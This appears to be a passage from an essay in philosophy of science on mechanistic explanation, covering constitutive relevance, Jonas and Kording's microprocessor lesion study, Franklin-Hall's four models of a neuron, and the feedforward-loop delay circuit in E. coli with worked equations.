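A different repair does not use interventions. Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and constitutive relevance*, draws on J. L. Mackie's theory of causation to define relevant parts, and Jens Harbecke has developed a similar view. Mackie observed that when we say a short circuit caused a fire, we mean that it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, even though the short circuit was not enough by itself and something else could have started a fire. Applied to mechanisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that a component is insufficient for the phenomenon by itself but is a non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, though not necessary, for it.

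This definition handles redundancy well. Let *L* and *R* stand for the activity of the left and right kidneys, and *O* for everything else needed to regulate the blood. The sets {*L*, *O*} and {*R*, *O*} are each sufficient. *L* is not redundant in the first set, because *O* alone is not enough, and the same is true of *R* in the second. Both kidneys are therefore components, even though removing one makes no difference. A small piece of the hippocampus and the bicycle's bracket can qualify in the same way.

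The heart also qualifies, because no set of activities is enough for a rat to reach the platform unless its heart is beating. One could restrict the definition to parts whose activities vary with the rat's choice of direction, but this would reintroduce something very like the top-down test.

By-products are also a problem for any account based on regularities. Suppose that blood flow in a region of the brain rises in a certain way only when its neurons have been active, and that their activity, given suitable conditions, is enough for a person to perform the task. The rise in blood flow, together with those conditions, then guarantees that the person performs the task. The rise therefore looks like a component, as a falling barometer looks like an explanation of a storm. An experimenter could show that it isn't one by preventing the rise, as Craver suggests. The regularity account better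 explains what makes redundant parts relevant than mutual manipulability does, but it still seems to need interventions to rule out mere correlates.

### The same methods on a known mechanism

Neuroscientists have no complete plan of the brain to check their lists of components against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that does have such a plan, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire.

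Jonas and Kording simulated a chip running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they studied how the chip started each one. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still loaded. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from loading. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. A researcher who did not know the chip's design might conclude that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong.

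This conclusion would be badly wrong, because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed, of these three games, might be essential to many others. Finding no effect also doesn't show that a transistor is idle, because another program might depend on it.

Recording activity did not correct the error. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular features of what an animal sees. They examined five and knew from the design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The variation probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

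A transistor could therefore pass both of Craver's tests, because disabling it stops Donkey Kong from loading and loading Donkey Kong makes it switch. The transistor is part of the mechanism by which the chip loads the game, so this isn't a counterexample to mutual manipulability. But we learn very little about how the chip works from knowing that the transistor belongs to the mechanism. An engineer would explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. This explanation mostly ignores individual transistors and describes the larger circuits they make up. A complete list of the transistors that pass the tests would not show how to group them into those circuits. It is also disputed whether such tests can exclude arbitrary pieces of a system.

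Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by having the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation. Morris's visible platform similarly helped narrow down what the lesion had taken away from the rats, by showing that animals without a hippocampus could still see, swim and try to escape. The chip experiment had no comparable control to separate the transistors' contributions to the three games.

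Jonas and Kording are cautious about generalising between brains and processors, but most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to understand. Neurons are more varied than the chip's single type of transistor, and a damaged brain can reorganise itself. The chip also behaves deterministically, and experimenters can disable any part of it without disturbing the rest, as researchers can now also do with the units of a language model. Lesions showed which transistors a game needed, but they did not reveal the adders and registers that explain why it needed them.

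## Four true descriptions of one neuron: the objection that the account does not pick out explanations

Jonas and Kording could disable one transistor at a time because the chip's designers had already divided it into transistors, but a neuron comes with no such division. Biologists usually describe a neuron in terms of channels and ions, but a description in terms of slices or atoms can be just as true. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the new mechanists cannot give a principled reason why the channels explain what a neuron does and the slices do not. She combines the best proposals of several mechanists into one theory and tests it on the kind of example those proposals were designed for.

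### One neuron, four models

The phenomenon to be explained is that a neuron releases neurotransmitter at its axon terminal when, and only when, neurotransmitter reaches its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Real neurons are less reliable, but Franklin-Hall thinks a version with probabilities would face the same problem. Mechanists already reject descriptions that give only the input and the output, so she offers four true descriptions of what happens in between.

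The textbook model begins with neurotransmitter molecules binding to receptors in the dendrite's membrane. These receptors are channels, and binding opens them. Sodium enters and depolarises the membrane around them, which opens nearby voltage-gated channels and lets in more sodium. This process repeats along the cell to the axon terminal, where voltage-gated calcium channels open. Calcium enters, and small sacs of neurotransmitter called vesicles fuse with the membrane and release their contents. Franklin-Hall accepts this as a good explanation.

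Suppose that whenever neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, the surrounding membrane also vibrates slightly, and that the vibration affects nothing else in the process. Then the membrane vibrates after exposure, calcium enters the terminal after the vibration, and release follows. A model made of these statements covers the process from input to output, and every statement in it is true. But the vibration only accompanies the events that cause release, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. Franklin-Hall calls this a causation error.

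Another model divides the neuron into four large chunks, each covering about a quarter of the length from the dendrites to the terminal. Exposure changes the state of the chunk nearest the dendrites, which changes the state of its neighbour, and so on until the chunk at the far end releases neurotransmitter. Every link is causal, but the model contains a carving error, because quarter-neurons seem to be the wrong parts.

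The remaining model describes the neuron's atoms and the laws by which they interact. Nobody could write it out, but it too would describe organised parts whose changes lead from exposure to release. Franklin-Hall calls its flaw a zooming error, which she regards as a special case of a carving error where the parts are natural enough but too small for the phenomenon.

Flawed models like these are easy to invent for any phenomenon. To exclude them, a mechanist needs three standards. The causal standard requires a model to describe causes and not just correlations. The carving standard requires it to divide the system into the right parts, and the levels standard requires it to do so at the right level of detail. Most mechanists accept all three, but Franklin-Hall asks whether they have said enough about any of them to show what is wrong with the flawed models. One could refuse to call the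 vibration model mechanistic, but this would only move the causal standard into the definition of a mechanism, and mechanists would still have to explain what the standard requires.

### Activities and the causal standard

Salmon and other earlier philosophers hoped to explain causation in terms of mechanisms. Most new mechanists instead use causation to explain how the parts of a mechanism fit together. They therefore need an account of causation, and they have either developed their own or borrowed one.

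On their own account, causes are activities. Peter Machamer and the philosopher Jim Bogen have defended this view with an argument from Anscombe, which Glennan (2010) sets out in *Mechanisms*. One thing can come from another on some occasion without similar things always coming from similar sources. When neurotransmitter opens a channel, it does so regardless of what happens to other channels. Bogen therefore objects to theories like Woodward's, which make the truth of a causal claim depend on what would have happened in other circumstances rather than on an activity that actually takes place.

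Glennan agrees with Bogen and Machamer that the connection between a cause and its effect is a fact about the particular case, but he denies that they have said what that connection is. "Producing" and "bringing about" are synonyms for "causing", so defining activities as the producers of change explains little. Even if Anscombe was right that we understand causes through more specific verbs, a general word still needs a general meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar complaint to Stathis Psillos. It also reports Woodward's criticism that accounts based on activities do not explain how causal relevance relates to explanatory relevance.

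Franklin-Hall's example of the vibrating membrane shows why Woodward's criticism matters. Vibrating is an activity, and the membrane does vibrate, but this contributes nothing to the entry of calcium. A list of acceptable activities would not reveal this, because the same activity can produce one effect and be irrelevant to another.

Franklin-Hall describes two ways to improve a theory of activities. One is to state what distinguishes causal processes, as Salmon did when he proposed that they can transmit a mark. The other is to specify which activities there are and reject false candidates, much as Descartes accepted properties like extension and velocity and rejected the "substantial forms" of his contemporaries. Bogen and Machamer do neither. Bogen holds that no informative general description separates activities that produce an effect from goings-on that don't, and both leave it to scientists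 to identify activities. They can therefore say only that competent scientists would not accept the vibration model.

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson instead defend activities by arguing that they give a simpler picture of the world. When a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, one activity involves both molecules, whereas a theory of dispositions has to give each molecule its own disposition. Kaiser doubts that this is the right way to count, since a theory with many kinds of disposition may still need fewer basic categories. Even if Illari and Williamson are right, their argument supports the existence of activities but doesn't show which ones matter to a given phenomenon.

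Borrowing an account of causation works better. On Woodward's theory, the vibration is not a cause of calcium's entry into the terminal, because calcium would still enter if one held the membrane still while neurotransmitter binds to the receptors. Psillos objects that Woodward tells us how to find out whether such claims are true but not what makes them true. Glennan illustrates the problem with someone who flips a switch and sees a light come on. We learn that the switch controls the light by flipping it at other times, but we want to know whether it turned on the light this time.

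Psillos would fill the gap with laws of nature. He follows a tradition that treats laws as the best summary of everything that happens in the world. Glennan replies that whether this switch turned on this light should not depend on events elsewhere. He suggests instead that the wiring between them makes it true that the switch turned on the light. He admits that this kind of answer is not always available. If two masses attract each other and no further mechanism connects them, we have to accept the causal connection as a brute fact.

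These are real disputes about causation, but none of them changes the verdict on the vibration. Franklin-Hall grants that borrowing an account of causation may be the right decision, but she objects that a mechanist who does so has to contribute something elsewhere, presumably by saying what the right parts and levels are. This seems fair as a point about credit, but a theory of explanation can use an idea it did not invent. The causal standard is therefore a problem only for mechanists who rely on activities. The quarter-neurons are a more serious problem, because every connection between them is a cause on anyone's account.

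### Quarter-neurons as components

The carving problem is to say which of the many ways to divide a system into parts yields an explanation. Mechanists distinguish components from mere pieces, which one can get by cutting up a system in any way. In his 2007 book, Craver lists four features of real parts, and Franklin-Hall tests the quarter-neurons against each.

A part is robust if several independent devices can detect it. Standard laboratory equipment can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of a channel. No device determines the parts by itself. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in each region, and the scientist decides where one part ends and the next begins. The two models differ slightly more than this suggests, because a membrane leaves a visible edge in a micrograph and the border between two quarters does not. But visible edges are a poor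 guide to components, since the textbook model omits the cell's nucleus, which also has one.

Manipulability means that scientists can use the part to change something else, which they can do with a quarter-neuron by stimulating it. Plausibility means that the part exists in ordinary conditions and not just in diseased cells or contrived experiments, which is true of a quarter-neuron because healthy neurons have quarters.

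Stability looks more promising, because a part with stable properties supports generalisations that hold in a range of conditions. But the result depends on how wide that range must be. If a little stability is enough, quarter-neurons have it. If components must be as stable as possible, mechanists face the unwelcome result that the best components are the basic particles of physics, and that proteins are poor ones, since many of them lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity.

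Franklin-Hall therefore constructs a more careful version on the mechanists' behalf, in which a component's relevant properties must be stable wherever the phenomenon itself is stable. If a receptor stopped responding to neurotransmitter under conditions in which the neuron still released it normally, that receptor could not explain the release. A quarter-neuron passes this test. It changes whenever anything inside it changes, but the only property that matters is its ability to pass on the signal, and it must keep this ability in any conditions in which the signal gets through. A mechanist could object that "passing on the signal" is an artificial property, but defending that objection would require an account of good properties as well as good parts.

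The quarters also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which asks whether changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Franklin-Hall finds the wording ambiguous and tries three readings:

- **Change what goes into the part.** If someone stimulates a quarter-neuron, the cell releases neurotransmitter.
- **Change how the part responds.** If a quarter-neuron can no longer pass on the signal, the neuron no longer responds to neurotransmitter at its dendrites.
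- **Change what goes into the whole.** If neurotransmitter reaches the dendrites, the output of every quarter-neuron changes.

The test Craver and colleagues proposed in 2021 does not seem to help, because the middle quarters lie causally between the input and the output. The regularity account has the same difficulty, because the four quarters together are sufficient for release and none is redundant.

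One could reply that these tests are meant only to determine whether a given part is relevant, and a quarter-neuron plainly is. On this view, it is not a flaw in mutual manipulability that the quarters pass. But then the mechanists' best-known test for components does not address the carving problem, and they need something else that does.

Requiring the parts to perform proper activities will not solve the problem either. The quarter model sounds empty partly because its parts only "change state". It is equally true that neurotransmitter excites one end of the cell, that each quarter depolarises the next, and that the last quarter secretes neurotransmitter, and biologists accept all these verbs. The model now sounds more respectable, but it still leaves out how a neuron does any of these things.

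Mechanists could require a description to use the parts that scientists in the field accept. Machamer and colleagues come close to this when they let a field decide where a description bottoms out. Franklin-Hall compares this requirement to defining a species as whatever group taxonomists call a species. The definition may give the right list, but it does not explain what taxonomists are trying to get right. A mechanist who adopted the requirement would describe which divisions scientists use without explaining why, and would have no way to criticise a field that had divided its subject badly.

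### One level down

The levels standard is meant to exclude the atomic model. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, scientists build a cascade of explanations. The channels and ions explain why the neuron releases neurotransmitter, and the parts of a channel explain why the channel opens. Each explanation accounts for a different phenomenon, and the lower ones do not replace the higher ones. A model of the whole neuron should therefore describe parts one level below the neuron.

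For mechanists, one thing is a level below another if it is an immediate component of the other's mechanism, regardless of size or scientific discipline. Franklin-Hall thinks this improves on the older picture of a world in fixed layers. But nobody can count levels this way without first identifying the components, so the carving problem also applies to the levels standard.

If the quarters are the neuron's immediate components, the channels inside them are components of components, two levels down. By the rule, we should then prefer the quarter model, and the textbook model would contain a zooming error. To get the intended result, we must already know that channels are components and quarters are not. Franklin-Hall sets aside why an explanation should stop one level down even if we can identify that level.

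Franklin-Hall accepts that the textbook model explains the neuron's behaviour, and allows that the mechanists' general framework may be right. She objects that they have named the distinctions that matter, such as the one between components and pieces, without saying what these consist in. She calls their account "a story half-told". She suggests that the covering-law theorists described science incorrectly because they were too distant from it, and that the mechanists may have kept too close to it to say anything surprising.

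### Modules and independent parts

Few mechanists seem to have answered the chapter directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, which Craver and his co-authors revised in 2024, does not list the chapter in its bibliography. But the entry does discuss how to divide a mechanism into parts, and its main suggestion comes from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. In a nearly decomposable system, the things inside a part interact more strongly with one another than with things outside it. If we draw the causes in a system as a network, algorithms can search for such clusters, regardless of what anyone thinks the parts should be.

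Evolution also gives us a reason to expect such clusters in living things. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, retell Simon's story of two watchmakers. Hora assembles stable components and then combines them, while Tempus holds every piece in place until the whole watch is stable. When they are interrupted, Hora loses only the component he is working on, but Tempus has to start again, so Hora prospers. Simon concludes that systems with separable parts are more likely to evolve.

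This criterion counts in favour of channels. A channel is a single protein whose atoms hold one another in place, whereas the border between two quarters runs through fluid and membrane, where molecules interact as readily across the border as on either side of it. But a large chunk of almost anything will do reasonably well on Simon's measure, because its contents interact mostly with one another. How one quarter affects the next depends largely on the voltage where they meet. Neuroscientists who simulate neurons on a computer often divide them into short segments for this reason, although they also include the currents through the channels in each segment.

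According to the encyclopedia, people who ignore a system's natural clusters will probably struggle to find economical generalisations. But the quarter model's generalisation, "Each quarter depolarises the next", is about as economical as one can be. If economy were the aim, the quarter model would be better than the channel model.

Kaiser also argues that interaction strengths are hard to compare and that researchers have to choose a threshold. Measuring strength also fails to exclude background conditions and side effects that cause nothing further, such as the vibrating membrane. And clusters may not be necessary for explanation. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013) argues that some explanations in systems neuroscience do not break a system into separate parts or assign it localised operations. Mechanists must then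 either extend their theory to cover these explanations or accept them as counterexamples.

Woodward's related condition (2002) is that each part's behaviour can be altered separately. The textbook model and the quarters both meet it. In the textbook model, a drug that blocks sodium channels need not affect how calcium channels respond to voltage. The quarters are harder to alter separately in practice, since a drug in the fluid around the cell, or a mutation in the gene for the sodium channel, would change the behaviour of several at once. But the condition concerns what is physically possible, and one could apply the drug to a single stretch of the cell.

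The mechanist could also reply that explanations should include only what is relevant, so a component must contain nothing irrelevant. This would exclude quarter-neurons, since a quarter-neuron as a whole matters to the release of neurotransmitter but contains a great deal that does not. It would probably exclude channels as well, since some of a protein's atoms could be different without affecting how it works. A strict enough version of the requirement would leave only the atoms that make a difference, which would replace the carving error with a zooming error.

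### Different purposes, different parts

The encyclopedia also allows that our interests partly determine how we divide a mechanism into parts. We may want parts that show how it works, or parts that we can treat or repair. The encyclopedia holds that the facts determine the rest, as Kaiser does about the boundaries of mechanisms.

This makes the quarter-neurons seem somewhat less strange. Suppose a surgeon wants to know where along an injured nerve the signals fail. The surgeon can sensibly divide the axons into segments and test each one, and "the third segment is damaged" may be the best explanation of why no signal arrives. The same division is nearly useless to a pharmacologist trying to understand how an anaesthetic works. Whether a segment is a good part seems to depend on what we want to know.

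Franklin-Hall could accept all this. She agrees that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, and that people choose which behaviours to study. But in her example the models differ while the behaviour stays the same, so choosing the behaviour does not determine the parts. If a further purpose determines them, the mechanist has to say which purposes are explanatory. Otherwise the carving standard amounts to using whichever parts suit us. The surgeon's question also differs from Franklin-Hall's original one. Knowing where a signal fails is useful, but it doesn't explain how a healthy neuron responds to neurotransmitter.

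### Counting the questions a model can answer

A better reply is that the quarter model may explain something, since it contains some information about the mechanism. It implies that the signal travels along the cell from one end to the other rather than, for instance, through the surrounding fluid. The encyclopedia suggests asking how much explanatory information a model contains instead of whether it is explanatory. The quarter model could then count as a very poor explanation, and the mechanist would need only a way to measure how poor it is.

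Woodward's what-if questions supply a measure, because we can compare models by which of these questions they answer.

| Change | Textbook model | Quarter model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the voltage-gated sodium channels | The cascade never starts, the calcium channels stay shut, and the neuron releases nothing | No answer |
| Remove the calcium outside the cell | The cascade reaches the terminal and the calcium channels open, but no calcium enters and the neuron releases nothing | No answer |
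| Disable the third quarter | The cascade stops there and the neuron releases nothing | The neuron releases nothing |

Both treatments prevent release, but the textbook model also shows how their effects differ. With the sodium channels blocked, an experimenter could still make the terminal release neurotransmitter by depolarising it directly, because the calcium channels would open and let calcium in. Without calcium outside the cell, the same stimulation would not cause release. The quarter model cannot distinguish these cases because it has no term for sodium channels or calcium, and it implies that activating the last quarter will always lead to release.

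A defender of the quarters could give each one more states. One state might mean that its sodium channels are blocked and another that there is no calcium around it. The model could then be used to answer the same questions as the textbook model, but only because its new states would represent the textbook model's parts. The problem with the original quarter model seems to be that, although its parts are real and causally connected, dividing the cell this way hides the differences on which release depends. With this measure, we can therefore explain why the textbook model is better without simply deferring to scientists.

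Unfortunately, it appears to favour the atomic model even more. Any drug that blocks a sodium channel does so because of how its atoms are arranged, and the atomic model implies what happens when those atoms reach the channel. It also implies what would happen if one amino acid in the channel were different, which the textbook model does not. If explanations improve as they answer more questions, the atomic model is the best of the four, even though it was supposed to contain a zooming error.

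One could object that nobody could get these answers out of the atomic model. Someone with the full list of atoms would not even know which of them made up a sodium channel. This is a good reason to leave the atomic model out of textbooks, but it concerns the limits of human minds, so a reductionist can accept it and still hold that the atomic model is the better explanation in principle. Counting only questions about channels and calcium does not help either, because the textbook model would come out better only because someone had chosen the questions to suit it.

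Woodward has a more principled reason for leaving out detail. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, discusses it using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at something scarlet. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Woodward proposed in 2010 that an explanation should convey when the outcome would have been different and leave out distinctions that don't affect it. The atomic model includes vast numbers of such distinctions, because countless arrangements of atoms end in the release of neurotransmitter.

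Blanchard reports that Woodward later gave up the second part of this proposal because of an example from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a quantity *Y* equals 6 whenever another quantity *X* equals 3 or 22. If *X* is 3, "because *X* was 3" seems no worse an explanation of *Y*'s value than "because *X* was either 3 or 22". Without a rule against idle distinctions, the atomic model's extra detail is no longer a fault. Blanchard is not convinced that the example justifies giving up the rule.

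Franklin-Hall sees the opposite danger in Woodward's approach. In a companion paper, *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016), she argues that it puts no effective limits on the variables an explanation may use. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food. The explanation "because it saw something red, or someone tickled it or offered it food" covers more of the conditions under which it pecks, so Woodward's standard seems to rank this above "because it saw something red", though hardly anyone would agree with that ranking.

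Blanchard replies that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. The long disjunction does this badly because it leaves open which of the three things happened, and therefore what one would have had to change. The reply also counts against the quarter-neurons, because someone who knows only that a quarter changed state has little idea what to alter inside it. But Blanchard limits the argument to single events. When someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks it is appropriate to list all the causes of pecking. Franklin-Hall's phenomenon is also general, since it is a capacity of neurons rather than a single release, so Blanchard's argument does not settle how much detail an explanation of it should include.

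## A delay circuit in bacteria: how much detail an explanation needs

Molecular biologists explain some cell behavior with diagrams of three letters and three arrows. Each letter stands for a gene and the protein it encodes, and each arrow means that a protein switches on a gene. In a coherent feedforward loop, X switches on Y, and X and Y together switch on Z. When a signal activates X, Z switches on after a delay, but when the signal ends, Z switches off at once. The usual explanation of this asymmetry doesn't mention the structure of any molecule, so it is a good case for asking how much detail an explanation needs and why it should include no more.

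### Why Z starts late

X and Y are transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and change how often the cell copies that gene into messenger RNA. The cell already contains X, but X is inactive until the signal arrives, often as a small molecule that binds to it. The cell then begins to make Y. Z's gene needs both X and Y (AND logic), so the cell starts making Z only after enough Y has accumulated.

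Suppose the cell makes Y at a constant rate *b* and loses a constant fraction *a* of it per minute. If *y* is the amount of Y at time *t*, then

dy/dt = b − ay

The amount stops changing when production equals loss, so the steady level is Y = b/a. If there is no Y at the start,

y(t) = Y(1 − e^(−at))

Z starts at the time T when *y* reaches a threshold K. Setting y(T) = K gives e^(−aT) = 1 − K/Y, and therefore

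T = (1/a) ln(1/(1 − K/Y))

Growing bacteria lose most proteins by dilution, so the amount of a protein halves in about the time a cell takes to divide. If that time is 60 minutes, *a* is (ln 2)/60, or about 0.0116 per minute. If K is 20% of Y, the delay is 86.6 × ln 1.25, or about 19 minutes.

Z turns off without this delay when the signal ends, because it needs X as well as Y and X becomes inactive quickly. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. In ten minutes Y reaches only 11% of its steady level, so a ten-minute signal does not turn Z on. After a long signal, Y takes about 139 minutes to fall back to the threshold. If the signal returns within that time, Z starts immediately.

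The same equations answer other questions about what would happen if the loop were different:

| Change to the loop | Delay before Z starts |
|---|---|
| None | 19 minutes |
| Raise the threshold to 50% of Y's original steady level | 60 minutes |
| Double the production of Y | 9 minutes |
| Double the rate at which the cell loses Y, with production unchanged | 22 minutes |
| Delete the gene for Y | Z never starts |

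### The loop in living cells

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested whether a real loop behaves like this, using the genes that let the bacterium *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose. X is CRP, a protein that becomes active when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that builds up when glucose runs out. Y is AraC, which switches on the arabinose genes (Z) if arabinose is present.

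Mangan and colleagues added or removed cAMP in sudden steps and tracked the genes' activity with a green fluorescent protein. For comparison, they used the lactose genes, which respond to cAMP without a feedforward loop. The arabinose genes turned on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes when cAMP appeared, but turned off with no extra delay when it disappeared. When *E. coli* moves between growth conditions, stray pulses of cAMP last about as long as the measured delay, so the loop may keep the cell from making enzymes it doesn't need.

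The agreement between 19 and 20 minutes means little, since the 19 came from round numbers chosen for illustration. The formula is also only approximate for this system, because AraC represses its own gene, so the cell doesn't make AraC at a constant rate. This changes the length of Z's delay but not its cause.

A comparison with the lactose genes can't by itself show that the loop causes the delay, since the two sets of genes differ in other ways. Alon's group found better evidence in the genes for the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with. Either X or Y alone is nearly enough to keep Z going in that system, so the loop should delay the stop instead of the start. The genes stayed on for about an hour after X's activity ended, and this delay disappeared when the researchers deleted the gene for Y.

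Feedforward loops are also common. According to biocircuits' *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a map of gene regulation in *E. coli* contains 42 of them, while random networks in which every gene keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows contain 7 ± 5. This suggests that evolution has favoured the pattern, but doesn't show why. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* still describes the loop's importance for filtering noisy signals as a hypothesis. The equations explain how the loop delays Z whether or not the delay benefits the cell.

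### Leaving the molecules out

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that explanations like this one are mechanistic even though they include so little detail about the parts. They thought mechanists had paid too little attention to how a pattern of connections can produce a behaviour. A diagram that leaves out what the parts are made of makes the pattern's contribution easier to see. The loop supports their view because its behaviour depends on how the arrows converge on Z. A plain chain, in which X switches on Y and Y alone switches on Z, also has a delay at the start, but Z then stays on after the signal ends until Y has fallen below the threshold.

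Leaving out the molecules can also make an explanation more informative. "Any loop wired like this delays Z" is a stronger claim than "any loop wired like this and built from CRP and AraC delays Z", because it covers more loops. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, go further, holding that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation needs abstraction. If the phenomenon is general, some of that abstraction identifies which features of the parts produce it in every case.

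*Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* gives a still more abstract description, which replaces Y with a time lag. The signal reaches Z by two routes, one slower than the other, and the loop's main behaviours follow from the difference between the lags and from the logic by which Z combines the routes. This description covers loops with any number of steps on the slow route, and it explains why a delay occurs only at the start about as well as the original equations do. But it has no term for the threshold or for the production of Y, so it takes the length of the delay as given and can't explain why the slow route takes 20 minutes.

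Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended a more radical view in 2014. Their main example is a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few rules. Real fluids contain nothing like this grid, yet the model reproduces the way they flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that this "minimal model" explains the flow because physicists can show that the details on which it differs from real fluids don't affect the flow, not because it represents features of real fluids accurately.

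Explaining the loop doesn't require such a radical view. Its variables correspond to amounts and rates in the cell, so it satisfies the mapping requirement that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations met only in part. But Batterman and Rice are right that someone who leaves out details should be able to say why they don't matter. For the loop, the derivation explains much of this. Only *a*, K and Y appear in the formula, so two proteins with the same values produce the same delay, whatever their shapes. This is true only if the formula's assumptions hold, and AraC's repression of its own gene does matter. Biologists therefore have to find out which details are irrelevant in each system.

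### More detail or more relevant detail

These arguments seem to count against mechanists only if mechanists think that adding detail always improves an explanation. Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never held this view. They define a complete explanation as one that includes all and only the relevant factors, so adding irrelevant detail does not make an explanation more complete. They do accept that including more of the relevant factors is better, other things being equal. They also treat phenomena as contrasts, so we have to ask why one thing happened rather than another before we can tell which factors are relevant.

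This works well for the loop. The wiring, the AND logic and the time Y takes to accumulate explain why Z starts late rather than immediately. Explaining why the delay is 20 minutes rather than 10 also requires the values of K, *a* and *b*. A diagram without numbers can therefore answer the first question completely but the second only poorly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports a somewhat different defence, from Craver's personal correspondence. He says he is not committed to "the more details the better", since scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out and an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy. But a detail left out for practical reasons may still be relevant. On this defence, the diagram of the loop is a convenient extract from a better explanation, whereas on the defence in terms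 of contrasts, it may already be as good as an explanation of that contrast can be.

The second defence has a problem, because details below the level of the loop are relevant too. A mutation that weakens AraC's binding to DNA raises K, which lengthens the delay. The shape of the part of AraC that binds DNA is therefore relevant to why the delay is 20 minutes rather than 10, and so are the atoms that give it that shape. If a complete explanation includes every relevant factor, it includes these. Craver and Kaplan have excluded details that make no difference, but they have not said why an explanation should leave out details that do.

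### Black boxes

In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem. She had earlier argued that mechanists cannot say what is wrong with an atomic model of a neuron, a flaw she called a zooming error. Here she asks how any causal theory of explanation can account for why an explanation would ever be better if it left out the workings of a part, when those workings affect the outcome.

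Franklin-Hall's example is the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares on a white background. Most people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. In the classic explanation, light-sensitive cells in the retina excite the ganglion cells next to them and inhibit the ones around those. A ganglion cell for a crossing receives inhibition from bright areas on four sides, and one for a point along a line receives it from only two, so the crossing looks darker. Vision scientists dispute this explanation, but she points out that it would be a good one if it were true, and that its rivals have the same form. The classic explanation treats each cell as a black box that gives a certain output for a certain input, and the explanation of the loop treats proteins and genes in the same way.

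Biologists know a good deal about how AraC works, but they leave those details out when they explain the loop's delay. Neither ignorance of what is inside the black box nor the limits of human minds explains this omission very well. Franklin-Hall thinks black boxes are too common in science for their value to be merely practical, although she admits that enough practical considerations can explain away almost any practice.

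### Strevens and the removal of details

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a rule for removing details in his 2008 book *Depth*. He starts with a description of causes that implies the event occurs. He then removes anything the description can lose while still implying the event, since it made no difference. He makes what remains as abstract as possible while it still implies the event. To keep the description from becoming too abstract, he also requires that the systems it covers all produce the event in much the same way.

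For the arabinose genes, Strevens's rule removes the position of the flask in the laboratory and the gravity of nearby buildings. It also replaces the exact location of each AraC molecule with a range for their concentration. But it keeps the steps by which cAMP changes CRP, and by which CRP and AraC start the copying of a gene, because without some description of them the account would not physically connect cAMP with Z. The explanation under this rule is therefore an abstract but physical account of the process each arrow represents, which contains considerably more detail than the loop.

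Strevens allows explanations that take some facts as given, which he calls a framework. A biologist who takes it as given that CRP activates the gene for AraC can stop at the loop. But as Franklin-Hall reads him, such an explanation is never the best one, because a standalone explanation has to describe what is inside its black boxes. The requirement that systems work in much the same way also makes it hard to give a single explanation of all feedforward loops, because biologists find the same pattern in networks of neurons, where the arrows stand for entirely different physical processes.

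### Woodward and the choice of variables

Woodward's original account favours opening the boxes, as it favoured the atomic model of the neuron. In 2010 he proposed leaving out distinctions that don't affect the outcome, a principle known as proportionality, to help with this. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that interventionists define such virtues without reference to the audience. On their view, context determines which contrast we want to explain, but once the contrast is fixed, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is listening.

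For the loop, proportionality seems to favor "Z started because Y rose above K" over "Z started because Y reached exactly 23% of its steady level". Franklin-Hall argues that it doesn't support such preferences, because Woodward lets a variable be anything with at least two values. In one of her examples, a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour, and would have crashed at any speed above 30. The natural explanation is that it was going faster than 30. But a variable whose only values are 50 and 20 is just as proportional, since switching between them changes whether the car crashes, and neither value contains a distinction that makes no difference. In the loop, a variable whose only values are "Y is at 23%" and "Y is at 5%" is likewise as proportional as one whose values are "above K" and "below K".

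The obvious fix, requiring a variable's values to cover all the possibilities, rules out the variable with values of 23% and 5%, because Y could be at 40%, but it also makes the explanation too vague. Z might have started because of a mutation, so the variable would need values like "something sufficient to start Z was present", which explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall's pigeon raises the same problem, because it would also have pecked if someone had tickled it.

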